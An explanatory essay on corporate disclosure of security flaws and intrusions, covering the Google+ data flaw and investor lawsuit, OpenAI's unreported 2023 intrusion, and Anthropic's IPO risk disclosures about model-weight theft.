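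In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had existed since 2015. When a user gave an outside app access to their profile, the app could also read information that the user's friends had shared with the user but not made public, such as email addresses, occupations and ages. Google fixed the flaw at once and tried to find out whether any app had misused it.

From logs covering only two weeks, Google estimated that the flaw might have affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 apps could have used the faulty connection. It found no evidence that any developer knew of the flaw or had misused any data. But two weeks is less than 2 percent of the vulnerability window, so the logs would almost certainly have missed an app that collected data once, at a random time. If the chance of such misuse was 10 percent before the search, finding nothing would have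 lowered it only to about 9.9 percent. The search was more likely to detect an app that was still collecting data in March 2018, provided Google could distinguish misuse from normal requests.

Google decided not to tell the public about the flaw. An internal committee decided against notifying users, and chief executive Sundar Pichai knew of the plan. In an internal memo, legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention and invite comparison with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. The Wall Street Journal, which had seen the memo, revealed Google's decision on 8 October 2018. Google announced the flaw and the closure of the consumer version of Google+ the same day.

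Google said it did not notify users because it could not accurately identify whom to inform, had found no evidence of misuse, and saw nothing users or developers could do in response. The first two reasons depended heavily on the missing logs, so Google's short retention period helped justify its decision not to notify users. An AI company could reason the same way about its weights, since it may find no evidence of theft and nobody outside the company can disable a stolen copy.

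Investors sued Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its annual report had warned that security and privacy problems could damage its business, and its quarterly reports of April and July 2018 said these risks had not materially changed. A district court dismissed the lawsuit, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived much of it. The court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. This applied even though Google had fixed the flaw, because its reputation could still suffer.

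The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the investors' allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in 2022, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, before any trial and without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in a case against Facebook, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question.

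The investors did not have to show that anyone had misused the Google+ data. Two risks had allegedly come true: Google had found a serious flaw, and it could not determine the harm. A listed AI company with an unresolved flaw should therefore report the flaw separately from any theft, which it can describe as a possibility. If the flaw would matter to investors, the company should disclose that it found the flaw, how long it was open and what part of that time the logs cover, rather than write that its systems "could" contain such flaws.

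### The intrusion that OpenAI kept private in 2023

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, who said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

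OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so did not see a threat to national security.

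Unlike Google, OpenAI knew that an intruder had taken something. It also told far more people within the company, which gave employees a chance to question the decision. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. It dismissed him in 2024 and says it did not do so because he raised these concerns.

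OpenAI's first reason follows the logic of privacy law, which mostly addresses harm to the people described in the data. It would have applied equally if the intruder had taken a complete model, since weights normally contain no customer records. The second reason depended on knowing who the intruder was, which can be hard to establish, and a private individual can sell what they took. Telling the FBI would have been a way to check OpenAI's belief about the intruder, because the FBI might have been able to compare the intruder's addresses and methods with other cases.

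No reporting law clearly required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. It was not listed on a stock exchange, and the SEC adopted its four-day disclosure rule only in July 2023. The general ban on securities fraud applies to private companies when they sell shares. It forbids misleading statements but creates no general duty to announce break-ins.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to offer shares to the public for the first time. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warns that hackers could gain unauthorised access to proprietary data, including information about Anthropic's models. It names states and insiders as possible culprits, and mentions that someone might get a job at the company under a false identity. The warning is broad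 enough to include theft of weights, though CBS News does not quote a passage that mentions weights.

Saying that model weights "could" be stolen carries more legal risk in a registration statement than in a quarterly report. Investors who sue over a quarterly report generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A company that goes public soon after fixing a serious vulnerability therefore has a strong reason to find out, before it files, how far back its logs go.

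Anthropic has used a public risk report to disclose at least one exploited flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers used the flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets programs send requests to a model. The access path stayed open for several weeks and included Claude Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The report states that nobody took model weights. This denial is more convincing than most because an ordinary API key lets its holder use a model but not download it.

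In November 2026, soon after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from that month to January, partly to protect model weights better. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said that no security or safety incident, or well-founded concern about one, had prompted it. There is no sign that his statement was untrue. But investors can now sue over such a statement if it is misleading, so a listed company still investigating whether an attacker could have reached its weights would have to word it carefully.
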